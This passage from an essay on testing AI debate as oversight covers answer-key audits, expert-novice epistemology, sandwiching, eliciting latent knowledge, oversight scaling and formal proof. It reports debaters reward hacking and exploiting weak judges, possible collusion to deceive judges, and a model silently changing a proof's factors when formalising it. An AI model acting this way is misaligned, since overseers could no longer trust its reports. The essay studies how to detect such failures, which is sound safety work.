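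OpenAI's auditors thus looked for errors where the models disagreed with the answer key. Elasky and colleagues also ran debates on another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, and used them in much the same way. In the transcripts they found cases where the tests didn't match the task description, and they produced a corrected version of the set.

Debates helped to correct the key that experimenters could use to score debates. Whether this is circular depends on how the auditors handle a debater's complaint. Suppose a critic says that a test requires the output in alphabetical order, although the task never mentions order. Anyone who can read the task and the test can check this, so the auditors don't have to trust the critic. If they changed the key merely because the critic had convinced a judge, they would be using a debate as evidence that debate was right.

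Checking only the disagreements has a subtler fault. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 two-choice questions, and the key is wrong on 50, independently of the judge:

| | Key is right | Key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right | 760 (they agree) | 40 (they disagree) |
| Judge is wrong | 190 (they disagree) | 10 (they agree) |

She matches the key on 770 questions, so her score starts at 77%. The auditors inspect all 230 disagreements and correct the 40 errors they find in the key. Her score rises to 81%, although her true accuracy is 80%, because the auditors haven't checked the ten questions on which she and the key made the same mistake. Checking only disagreements can raise her score but never lower it. The auditors could fix this by also inspecting a random sample of the agreements.

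In this example the excess is one point, but it would be larger if the judge and the key tended to make the same mistakes, which could happen when AI models help to write the key. A language model generated the tests for the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used. These tests are better than the ones they replaced, but the model may have misread a problem in the same way as the debaters. A wrong program would then pass, and a judge who approved it would get credit. The puzzles are less vulnerable because a solution has to match a fixed grid.

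Answer keys written by people have similar weaknesses. Carro and colleagues wrote their own claims about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, and no specialist verified them. The key for the 121 claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) has better support, because experts had checked the claims against journal articles. If the articles were mistaken, however, a judge would lose marks for believing a debater who said so.

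Auditors can usually settle a complaint about a story or a programming test by reading it, but for a research-level mathematics problem they may need one of the few specialists in the field. As questions get harder, the capability gap begins to affect the people who maintain the answer key as well as the judge. If only the debaters can tell that an answer in the key is wrong, the auditors can either leave the error or take the debaters' word for it, and taking their word would make the test circular again.

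## How a less capable judge can tell which side is right

An auditor who can't check a debater's complaint about an answer key is in much the same position as a patient whose two doctors disagree. Both must choose between experts who know more than they do. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/two-expert problem and asks what evidence a novice could have for believing one expert over the other. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates already wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

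Goldman's novice has no opinions about the subject that she trusts enough to rely on, and she can't become an expert in time. He lists five kinds of evidence that she might still have:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. the agreement of other experts with one side
3. third parties' opinions of the two experts, including their formal qualifications
4. signs that an expert has an interest in the answer or is biased
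5. the experts' track records

Most of these are ways of assessing the experts rather than the question. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices have little hope of settling the question themselves, but doubts that assessing the experts will reliably give them better justified opinions either.

### Statements a novice can check

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't find out for herself whether it is true, and exoteric if she can. An expert's argument often contains both. A patient can use a thermometer to check his doctor's claim that his temperature has fallen since Monday, but he can't check her claim that a drug blocks a certain enzyme. Even if he accepts both claims, he may not be able to tell how strongly they support the treatment she recommends.

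A statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2000, when Goldman was writing, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell without any training. If many of an astronomer's predictions like this come true, novices can conclude that she has a reliable way of knowing these things, even if they don't know how she does it.

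The same reasoning applies to repairs and cures. A customer who knows nothing about engines can see that her car starts again. A doctor who repeatedly cures patients is unlikely to have just been lucky, because she had thousands of medicines to choose from. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have, and that novices can also trust people trained by a proven expert.

Although this check is only possible later, it doesn't depend on the expert's word, so it avoids Roxanne's mistake with the fuel gauge. But Goldman admits that novices seldom have the records they need. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right.

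### Two experts with the same training

In AI debate, the two experts are often copies of one system. Suppose a hospital asks two copies whether a patient needs an operation. One argues that he does, the other that he doesn't, and a manager with no medical training has to judge.

Both copies share the system's track record in medicine. An excellent record would give the manager reason to think that the system knows medicine, but no reason to prefer one copy to the other. The same is true of qualifications, such as a high score in a medical exam or a favourable report from an outside laboratory.

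Evidence about interests can be very useful when the experts are people. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But training rewarded both copies for winning, so they have the same incentive. The manager can discount what both say, but she can't use that incentive to choose between them. They may also share a bias about medicine. If training has led the system to overrate surgery, the copy arguing against the operation may miss the best objections. Goldman says novices have a hard time detecting a bias that affects a whole field.

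The manager could ask ten more copies which side is right. To see why this would tell her little, suppose that an expert accepts 80% of the true claims in some field and 20% of the false ones. Her support for a claim is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who started at even odds should become 80% confident. A second expert adds to this only if the following ratio is greater than 1:

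P(second expert agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is true) ÷ P(second expert agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is false)

For an equally good expert who works independently, the ratio is again 4, so the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. For a disciple who believes everything his guru believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the novice should stay at 80%, however many disciples there are. Goldman adds that the ratio is still 1 if the disciple agrees with the guru only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong.

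Copies of an AI system come close to this. If a second copy repeats 95% of the first one's correct answers and 85% of its mistakes, its agreement raises the novice's confidence from 80% to only 82%.

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that opinions which aren't independent can sometimes add evidence. With people, this might happen when a disciple compares several gurus carefully before choosing one, because his choice is then some evidence that the guru is good. But a copy of an AI system didn't choose the system it was copied from. Asking models from different companies would probably help more, although they will have learned from much of the same text.

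Goldman thinks the experts' arguments can help a novice in two ways. She may see for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion, which he calls direct justification. Or she may infer from the way the debate goes that one expert knows more, which he calls indirect justification. If one expert answers every point and the other never rebuts those answers, that is a sign that the first knows more. A quick, smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have it too. It is weaker still when people are paid to be convincing, and training by debate also rewards AI systems for being convincing.

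Indirect justification doesn't work in the usual way when the debaters are two copies of the same model. Normally, a novice infers from an expert's better performance that the expert knows more and is therefore probably right. But the copies know the same things. If one consistently does better, perhaps it is defending the true answer. The judge can draw that conclusion only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, which is what Irving and colleagues claimed about debate and what people want to test.

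So the judge can use only one of Goldman's five sources, the arguments, to decide which copy to believe, and only as far as she can check them herself.

### Recognising an answer that someone else has found

Psychologists have studied when members of a group can recognise a correct answer that they didn't find themselves. In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions under which a problem has a demonstrable answer:

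1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as arithmetic.
2. It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise the correct solution when somebody proposes it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others that they are right.

When these conditions hold, a group needs only one member with the right answer to reach it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". *The more the merrier?* explains that when the third condition fails, members who got the answer wrong may not recognise the right one, and most of the group may never accept it.

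The best-known example is the Wason selection task. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back? Most people choose the A, and many add the 4. The correct answer is the A and the 7. Nothing on the back of the 4 can break the rule, but a vowel on the back of the 7 would.

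Groups do far better at this than people working alone. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, collect figures from three earlier studies:

| Correct when working alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|
| about 9% | 70% |
| 9% | 50% |
| 20% | 63% |

The task meets the third condition unusually well. Someone who has chosen the 4 can see her mistake within seconds when another member asks, "What if there's an E behind the 7?" *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reports that in studies of this kind, the strength of a member's argument, not the member's confidence, predicts whether the majority will change its mind.

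Ambardekar (2024) argues in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* that groups sometimes reach the right answer when no member began with it, because different people are right about different parts. This is a reply to the objection that a group only spreads an answer one member already had. The figures fit this reply, since if only 9% of people can solve the task alone, a group of six chosen at random has just a 43% chance of including one of them, yet 70% of answers in one study were correct. Ambardekar also describes an experiment in which researchers showed people their own arguments as if someone else had written them. Over half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument, and they did so more often when it was invalid. People thus seem to be better critics of other people's reasoning than of their own, which is encouraging for any procedure that includes an opponent.

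The members of these groups were trying to help each other, whereas AI debaters are trying to win. Competition may not spoil the effect, though. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, people who worked on the Wason task through competitive auctions learned just as much as people who discussed it. The study identifies two causes. Participants pooled information, and their payoffs gave them feedback on how well they were doing. But a judge of debates on questions nobody can answer gets no such feedback.

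Other problems are only partly demonstrable. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991) asked groups of four to work out a hidden rule, and compared them with four people working separately. The groups were as good as the best of the four at rejecting hypotheses that didn't fit the evidence, but only as good as the second best at recognising the correct one. This makes sense because a single example can refute a wrong rule, while a correct rule may be one of several that fit every example so far. A judge may likewise find it easier to see that one debater is wrong than that the other is right. If both answers could be wrong, catching one debater in a mistake doesn't show that the other's answer is correct.

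Groups can also talk themselves out of a correct answer. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed logically. About half worked alone, and the rest had to reach agreement in groups of three to five. The groups did better on valid arguments, with 81% correct against 68%. But they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as this one:

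1. No writers are actresses.
2. Some famous women are actresses.
3. Therefore some writers aren't famous women.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would also be true in a world where every writer was a famous woman who didn't act. Students working alone got an average of 1.22 out of two such arguments right, and those in groups got 0.99. Some students who would have seen the flaw by themselves seem to have gone along with the others. The difference may be due to chance, since the statistical test appears to have counted each student separately even though each group gave one answer. A second study with 115 students also found no significant difference. Still, discussion clearly didn't remove the bias. Every student could have understood the counterexample, but people have little reason to look for one when they already believe the conclusion.

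The panels of AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested had a similar weakness for following the majority.

### One dispute, argued through

People who disagree about AI debate mostly disagree about how often an honest debater can reduce a dispute to something like the 7 card. Critics say that false claims are often short and appealing, while the truth takes a long explanation, which gives an opponent more to attack. Suppose a true argument has 20 steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the judge would accept some mistaken objection. If these chances are independent, the probability that the judge would accept a mistaken objection to at least one step is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a capable opponent will look for that step.

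Defenders reply that the honest debater only has to find a flaw in the false claim, not give the whole explanation. If the opponent attacks one of the honest debater's own steps, the honest debater can attack that objection. The exchange continues until it reaches a point that the judge can settle.

We can try both views on a question that people often get wrong. If the world keeps its carbon dioxide emissions at the present level, will the amount of carbon dioxide in the air stop rising? Many people think so, because they expect the amount in the air to follow the same pattern as emissions. In fact it would keep rising for many decades. Imagine that Alice defends the popular answer and Bob the correct one:

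| Turn | Statement | What the judge can make of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes. If emissions stop growing, so will the amount in the air. | It sounds right to her. |
| Bob | No. Plants and oceans remove only about half of what we emit. A bath keeps filling if the tap runs faster than the drain. | She understands the bath, but has to take the figure on trust. |
| Alice | Plants and oceans remove more as the amount in the air rises. They will catch up with emissions within ten years. | She can see that this would answer Bob, but not whether it is true. |
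| Bob | They do remove more, but catching up would take far longer than that. | She can't check this either. |

The first two turns go as defenders of debate would expect. Alice's claim is short and appealing, but Bob can refute it without teaching the judge climate science. He shows her the mistake with a bath, which she already understands. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* reports a real experiment with a similar problem, which gives the defenders some support. Participants had to say how far emissions must fall to stabilise carbon dioxide levels. Ten minutes of discussion in groups of four significantly improved their success rate, mainly by helping them reject faulty reasoning, while the same time spent thinking alone didn't. Discussion in pairs made no significant difference either, which is less encouraging for a procedure with two debaters.

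Alice's second statement is harder to answer because half of it is true. The dispute is now about how fast the oceans absorb carbon dioxide. Bob can divide this into smaller questions about the chemistry of seawater and how quickly surface water mixes with deep water, but the judge may be unable to answer those either. In other disputes, Bob may know that Alice is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, as with obfuscated arguments. In this one, he could suggest waiting to see whether the amount of carbon dioxide in the air levels off, as novices could wait for the eclipse, but the judge may have to decide before then.

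Critics also object that a biased judge passes her bias on to the debaters. Suppose the judge thinks scientists usually exaggerate environmental problems. She can't check either of the last two statements, so she relies on her general opinion and believes Alice. If developers train the debaters on many verdicts like this one, Alice learns to steer disputes towards points where the judge's opinion will decide them. More capable debaters don't correct the bias, since each looks for whatever works best on this judge. Similarly, if customers expect to enjoy sweets three times as much as they will, competition between sweet makers will satisfy the mistaken demand efficiently.

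A defender of debate could answer that Bob will learn to steer the dispute too. The judge's opinion of scientists doesn't affect whether the bath overflows, so Bob should keep the dispute on the bath if he can. He lost control of it here because Alice found a relevant point that the judge couldn't check. Neither defenders nor critics have shown how often this will happen, though it surely depends on the subject and the size of the capability gap.

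The judge also needs a policy for claims that nobody disputes, such as Bob's statement that plants and oceans remove about half of our emissions. In some school competitions, judges treat an unanswered point as conceded, but this rewards whoever speaks last. If the judge instead accepts only what she can verify, she has to ignore Bob's figure, and without it she can't apply the bath analogy to carbon dioxide. As a middle course, some defenders recommend that when an opponent had plenty of time left to challenge a claim and didn't, the judge should take this as a sign that the claim would have survived a challenge.

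Accepting a figure because Alice didn't challenge it is sensible if she would have noticed a wrong figure and could have shown that it was wrong. But the judge can't tell from her silence whether she would have. Alice might not have known the true figure, or might have expected to lose an argument about it even if she was right. If the debaters are two copies of one system, both might believe the same wrong figure.

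### What the judge needs beforehand

A debate can help the judge only if she already has certain abilities. She must understand the subject well enough to follow the point that decides the dispute, and she must get that point right without relying on either debater. She must also notice when she can't judge a step, so that she doesn't fall back on her general opinions or on whoever sounds more expert. In the Wason task, nearly everyone has these abilities, because anyone who understands the rule can see that a vowel behind the 7 would break it. The judge of the carbon dioxide debate has them when the argument is about the bath, but not when it is about the oceans.

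A debater can teach the judge something by connecting it to what she can already check. Bob might explain that warm water holds less gas than cold, and remind her that a fizzy drink goes flat sooner on a hot day. She can confirm this in her kitchen, and it gives her a reason to doubt that warming oceans will catch up so quickly. But if he explains the chemistry of seawater without such a connection, and Alice says he left out an important reaction, the judge has to decide which of them to believe. They can debate that too, but the new debate will also end with a step she must judge for herself.

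This is why the debate can't give the judge all the understanding she needs to judge it. It can lead her from what she understands to a conclusion she would never have reached alone. But if she is wrong about the step at which the debate ends, a longer debate will help only if it leads to another step that she gets right. Her verdict doesn't show whether she got the final step right, so anyone relying on it needs other evidence that she can judge such steps.

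## Carrying results over to questions that nobody can check

People usually get such evidence by testing the judge on questions with known answers. They then trust her on questions whose answers nobody knows. This is the main practical reply to the argument against validation.

### Galileo's telescope

People test instruments this way. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, discusses Galileo, who pointed a telescope at the moon and saw mountains. The mountains might have been an effect of the lenses, and nobody could go to the moon to check. But anyone could point the telescope at a distant tower, note what it showed, and then walk there to check. The telescope was accurate about things people could inspect, which gave them a reason to believe what it showed of the moon.

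Cummins argues that philosophers can't calibrate their intuitions like this, although they use them much as scientists use observations. This is the argument against validation, applied to philosophy. For example, most readers feel that Roxanne learned nothing from ten days of reading her fuel gauge, and they count it against a theory of justification if it implies that she learned something. To calibrate that feeling, we would have to find out in some other way which beliefs are justified, and then we would no longer need the feeling.

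Like a telescope, AI debate can be checked independently when the question is whether a program has a security flaw, because engineers can inspect some programs thoroughly. It is more like intuition, which can't be checked this way, when the question is whether a tax is just. A city can test its citizens' assembly on whether past rent caps reduced the number of homes for rent, but it has no independent way to check the assembly's judgment of how much a tenant's security should count against a landlord's freedom.

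A good record on earth was not enough to show that the telescope worked on the sky. The engineer could choose her sample of footbridges at random, but Galileo could check the telescope only on things on earth. Some of his critics accepted that it worked there but denied that it worked on the sky, which they believed to be made of a different substance. Answering them requires a reason to think that light from the moon passes through the lenses in the same way as light from a tower. Likewise, a laboratory that tests debate on checkable questions needs a reason to think that whatever led the judge to the right answers will also operate on questions that nobody can check.

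### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way of testing oversight on present AI systems in 2021, and Samuel Bowman and colleagues formalised it in 2022. It is called sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Take a system that knows more medicine than most people but less than specialists:

1. People without medical training use the system to answer medical questions, following some procedure such as debate.
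2. The specialists give them no help.
3. The specialists then score the answers.

If the untrained people do nearly as well as the specialists, the procedure has let them get correct answers from a system with more knowledge than they have. The experiments with science-fiction stories use this design, but the people who wrote the answer key take the place of the specialists.

Sandwiching needs someone who knows more than the debaters to mark the answers, and nobody can do this once the system knows more than any specialist. The developers could then use a weaker system as the debaters and someone with even less training as the judge, so that specialists can mark the answers again. The gap in knowledge between judge and debaters may be as large as the one the developers care about, but we don't know that a gap of the same size has the same effect when the debaters know more. A patient may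 be unable to follow a nurse, and a professor may be unable to follow an AI system, but the AI system may be able to make mistakes look right to everyone alive. A test marked by specialists can only count mistakes that specialists can recognise.

### Two explanations of one score

Suppose the judge is right on 90 of 100 checkable questions. One explanation, the truth hypothesis, is that debate leads her to the correct answer because it is correct. Another, the persuasion hypothesis, is that she chooses whichever answer the debaters can make more persuasive, and on these questions that is usually the correct one.

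If both hypotheses predict that she will be right 90% of the time, any score she gets is as probable under one as under the other. The laboratory could run ten thousand more debates without learning anything about which hypothesis is true.

Now suppose that the persuasion hypothesis predicts only 80%. Each correct verdict is then 0.9/0.8 times as probable on the truth hypothesis, and each wrong verdict is 0.1/0.2 times as probable. For the whole record we multiply these together:

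(0.9/0.8)⁹⁰ × (0.1/0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 39

The record favours the truth hypothesis by about 39 to 1. Someone who had thought the persuasion hypothesis ten times as likely as the truth hypothesis should now think the truth hypothesis about four times as likely. If only 80 of the verdicts had been right, the record would have favoured the persuasion hypothesis by about 85 to 1.

What matters is therefore how far apart the predictions are, and the laboratory can influence this by its choice of questions. Imagine 1,000 questions, on 900 of which the true answer is also the more persuasive one:

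| More persuasive answer | Questions | Correct if she tracks truth 90% of the time | Correct if she always follows persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the true one | 900 | 810 | 900 |
| the false one | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The totals are the same, so a laboratory that reports only the overall score can't tell the hypotheses apart. It could tell them apart with a few dozen questions from the second row.

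Popular misconceptions, such as the one about carbon dioxide, are a good source of such questions. A laboratory could also find them through consultancy, by having a consultant argue for the wrong answer and keeping the questions on which this convinces people. Human consultants often convinced people of wrong answers in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so there should be plenty of these questions. The laboratory would then need new judges for the debates.

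Questions can also move from the first row to the second, because a more capable debater can make more false answers persuasive. The questions that nobody can check may already include many from the second row. People can usually check a question if they recognise the right answer when they see it, and that answer is also likely to persuade them. If the true answer is the more persuasive one on only 60% of the uncheckable questions, a judge who scored 90% in the test will answer 90% of them correctly under the truth hypothesis and 60% under the persuasion hypothesis.

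Neither hypothesis is likely to be exactly right. A judge probably tracks the truth when the dispute comes down to a step she can check, and otherwise sides with whoever is more persuasive. Her score on checkable questions then depends on how often disputes come down to such a step, which may happen much less often with questions that nobody can check.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a similar problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. The problem is how to get an AI system to report the information it has when people can't check the report. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, while the owners see nothing wrong.

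The owners could train the system to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding correct answers in cases where they know what happened. But two different ways of answering would earn the same rewards. The system could answer from its own information about the diamond, or it could predict what a person watching the camera would believe and give that answer. The two methods agree whenever the owners are right about the diamond, so they agree on every training case. They differ when the camera misleads the owners, and then the owners can't tell whether the system's answer is correct.

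One remedy is to stage thefts, in which an organiser hides the diamond and covers the lens without telling the people watching the camera. This resembles sandwiching, and it would expose a system that repeats what the watchers believe. But the system might instead have learned to say what the organiser would believe, and then it would pass every test she can set. Similarly, debaters could learn to defend whatever the best available specialists will accept, and nobody could distinguish this from telling the truth on questions where the specialists are right.

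Debate might help here, because an opponent can point out the theft. It could say that the shadow beside the diamond hasn't moved all day, and the owners could confirm this themselves. But if the only evidence is something the owners can't assess, they have only the two systems' conflicting claims to go on.

### As the gap grows

No test can include the most capable future systems, so a developer might measure how oversight changes as present systems become more capable and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried this with debate and three other games. They gave each AI model one rating as an overseer and another as a player trying to defeat oversight, and compared both with a rating of its general ability. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

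In the main debate experiment, on questions about common misconceptions, judges improved with general ability, but debaters did not get better at defeating them. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth the performance of both judges and debaters changed little with general ability. Engels and colleagues call the main result promising because it suggests that a good judge might remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

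The result supports debate less strongly than it appears to, though. A more capable judge would probably know more of the answers without any debate, which would also raise her rating. The debaters' flat rating is less surprising than it sounds, because a more capable system argues better for both the true answer and the false one. Engels and colleagues also point out that they assumed the debaters would oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

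They then asked whether a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger system in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next, and so on. Every stage has to succeed. To see why the number of stages matters, suppose the overseer starts with a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and loses one point of that advantage for each point by which the opponent is more able. The opponent at the end of the chain is 400 points more able than the first overseer:

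| Stages | Ability gap at each stage | Chance that one stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 85% | 52% |

Smaller gaps make each stage safer but require more stages, each of which can fail. Engels and colleagues applied their model to the four games with a gap of 400 points. Debate had the highest success rate, at 51.7%, and the others ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. If success in debate means picking the correct side out of two, a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time in a single stage, so even debate's rate is poor. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention that American rules require a commercial aircraft's fatality rate to be below one in 100,000 per hour.

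These debates were also about questions with known answers. The trend is about what happens as models become more capable, so applying it to questions that nobody can check requires a further assumption. A developer can at least test whether such trends hold. She could sort checkable questions into four levels of difficulty and seal the answers to the hardest. If judges are right 94%, 90% and 86% of the time on the first three levels, the trend predicts about 82% on the fourth. A result of 81% would slightly support extrapolating, while 60% would be a clear warning against it. She could repeat the test whenever harder questions become checkable, but the questions she cares about will always be beyond the last level she can test.

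### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Most experiments use debaters with no training in debate. This leaves out the main reason to expect trouble, which is that training would teach them to exploit a particular judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure progress, because they wanted to imitate a situation without one. They write, "If such labels existed, one would simply use them directly", which is premise 4 of the argument against validation.

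They compared three kinds of training:

| What earns the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge approves the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge approves it after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The answer matches the key | 77.3% |

Without a critic, the system soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure called reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important than the gain of two percentage points. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so she wouldn't know when to stop training.

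This is the best evidence so far that debate can withstand the pressure expected to make it fail. It also bears on whether longer exchanges help. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference with untrained debaters, and Kenton and colleagues found the same with their usual judge. But when Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge's verdicts more reliable and improved the solver's accuracy.

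Other results from the study favour the persuasion hypothesis. In early trials, the critic learned to exploit a weakness in the judge and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by restricting how much the critic could say, which also kept it from explaining subtle errors properly. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something constrains them. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which solvers became more accurate but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

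In another trial, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic, which learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it had trouble doing so and improved only slowly. Debate can track the truth only if being right makes it easier to persuade the judge, and in this trial that advantage was small.

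The answer key also showed whether the restrictions worked. Without one, a developer training debaters to assess drug trials would still suspect a critic that won nearly every debate, but might not notice one that won slightly too often. For Kenton and colleagues, the most important open question is whether debate has the same benefits in fields where nobody can verify the answers. They expect sound reasoning to be harder to distinguish from merely plausible reasoning in those fields than in mathematics.

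### Questions that time will answer

Some questions that nobody can check today will be easy to check in a year. A laboratory could hold debates now on whether a drug in a clinical trial will meet its target, seal the verdicts, and score them when the trial ends. A city could do the same with its assembly's prediction of how a rent cap will affect the number of homes available to rent.

This test has an advantage over sandwiching because it doesn't require specialists who know more than the debaters. Nobody knows the answer until the result arrives, so nobody can leak it to the judge or the debaters, and the AI systems can't have learned it in training. The test can therefore continue to work when AI systems know more than the specialists do.

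Chance makes the scores harder to interpret. If even the best possible forecaster would be right about such trials only 75% of the time, no procedure can reliably do better. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether its debates are right 75% of the time or only 65%. Getting 75 of 100 predictions right would favour the higher figure by only about 10 to 1. By the time the laboratory has collected a few hundred results, it may be using different debaters.

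The method works best for questions that resolve within months and whose results everyone can see. For example, people will learn whether a drug met its target but may never learn whether a different dose would have saved more lives.

Instead of waiting, researchers can use problems they have only just solved. The First Proof challenge used ten mathematical research problems that their authors had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes an attempt at all ten with an internal model. The problems' authors still know more about them than the system does, as specialists do in sandwiching. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

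### Formal proof

Mathematics also offers a way to check answers when no expert is more capable than the system. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a computer can check every step. Mathematicians only have to make sure that the theorem's statement in Lean means what they intended, and a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The computer's check doesn't depend on any debate, and it doesn't become less reliable as the proof's author becomes more capable.

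OpenAI's use of AI to produce mathematics shows both the promise and the limits of this method. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had formalised all ten in Lean without gaps. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that it also revised another fourteen.

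Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) includes the views of Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the work to be correct or repairable. But he thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Experts may struggle to find these errors. Infobae also cites a mathematician whose colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems.

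A laboratory could use the formalised results to test debate on research mathematics. It would hide the Lean proofs from the judge and have two systems argue over whether a theorem is true. To include false claims, it could alter a condition in a theorem and prove in Lean that the altered claim is false. The judge would then face questions that no human had answered before, and the laboratory could check the judge's answers without relying on a human expert's opinion.

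But the key would apply to the theorem, not necessarily to the written argument for it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI system a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the system used the correct factors without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the resulting proof, which is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

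They found mismatches in a much more important case, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. For instance, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean version requires five, so Lean has checked a weaker claim. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code doesn't show the written proof is right, but they don't say the proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

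In a test of debate, such mismatches would put errors into the answer key. If the question were whether the written proof about *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is correct, a judge who noticed the wrong factors would lose a point because Lean had accepted the "same" proof. The laboratory can avoid this by asking only about theorems, but it would then learn less about whether judges can follow arguments, which they must do for questions that have no Lean version.

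The formalised results may also differ from the rest. If they tend to be simpler, a judge could be right about 95% of them and only 70% of the others. Her overall accuracy would be 80%, but the laboratory would see only the 95%. Like the engineer with the footbridges, the laboratory could pick fifty unformalised results at random and pay to have each one proved or refuted in Lean. If forty are settled and the judge was right about 36 of those, her accuracy on all fifty must be between 72% and 92%, depending on the ten still unsettled.

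We would also need to know about the failed attempts. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Without these, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model's claimed proofs were wrong, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust its unchecked claims.

Some important results have no public check. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is convincing. Until the proof is public, everyone else has to rely on the committee's opinion, and even the committee may struggle to judge a proof that long.

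Outside mathematics and some kinds of software, people rarely have a formal version of the question. Lean can't check whether a drug is safe or whether a pension reform will work, because the answers depend on facts about patients and pensioners. Debates about theorems may also give the honest side an unusual advantage, since it can often point to a mathematical error. A judge who did well on those debates might still side with the more persuasive argument in a dispute about how to interpret a drug trial.

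## Tests of reliability that need no correct answers

Even when nobody can check a procedure's answers, now or later, a laboratory can compare those answers with one another. Nineteenth-century physicists tested thermometers this way because they had nothing more accurate to check them against.

### Regnault's thermometers

A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer that both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam will disagree in between. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of the subject, reports that when mercury reads 50, alcohol reads 44. To find out which is right, we need to know which liquid expands evenly as it gets hotter, and for that we need a thermometer we already trust.

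The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault set the true temperature aside and asked a question he could answer. If a type of thermometer is accurate, all thermometers of that type must agree with each other. Chang calls this test comparability. In 1847 Regnault published readings for mercury in different kinds of glass, set against an air thermometer:

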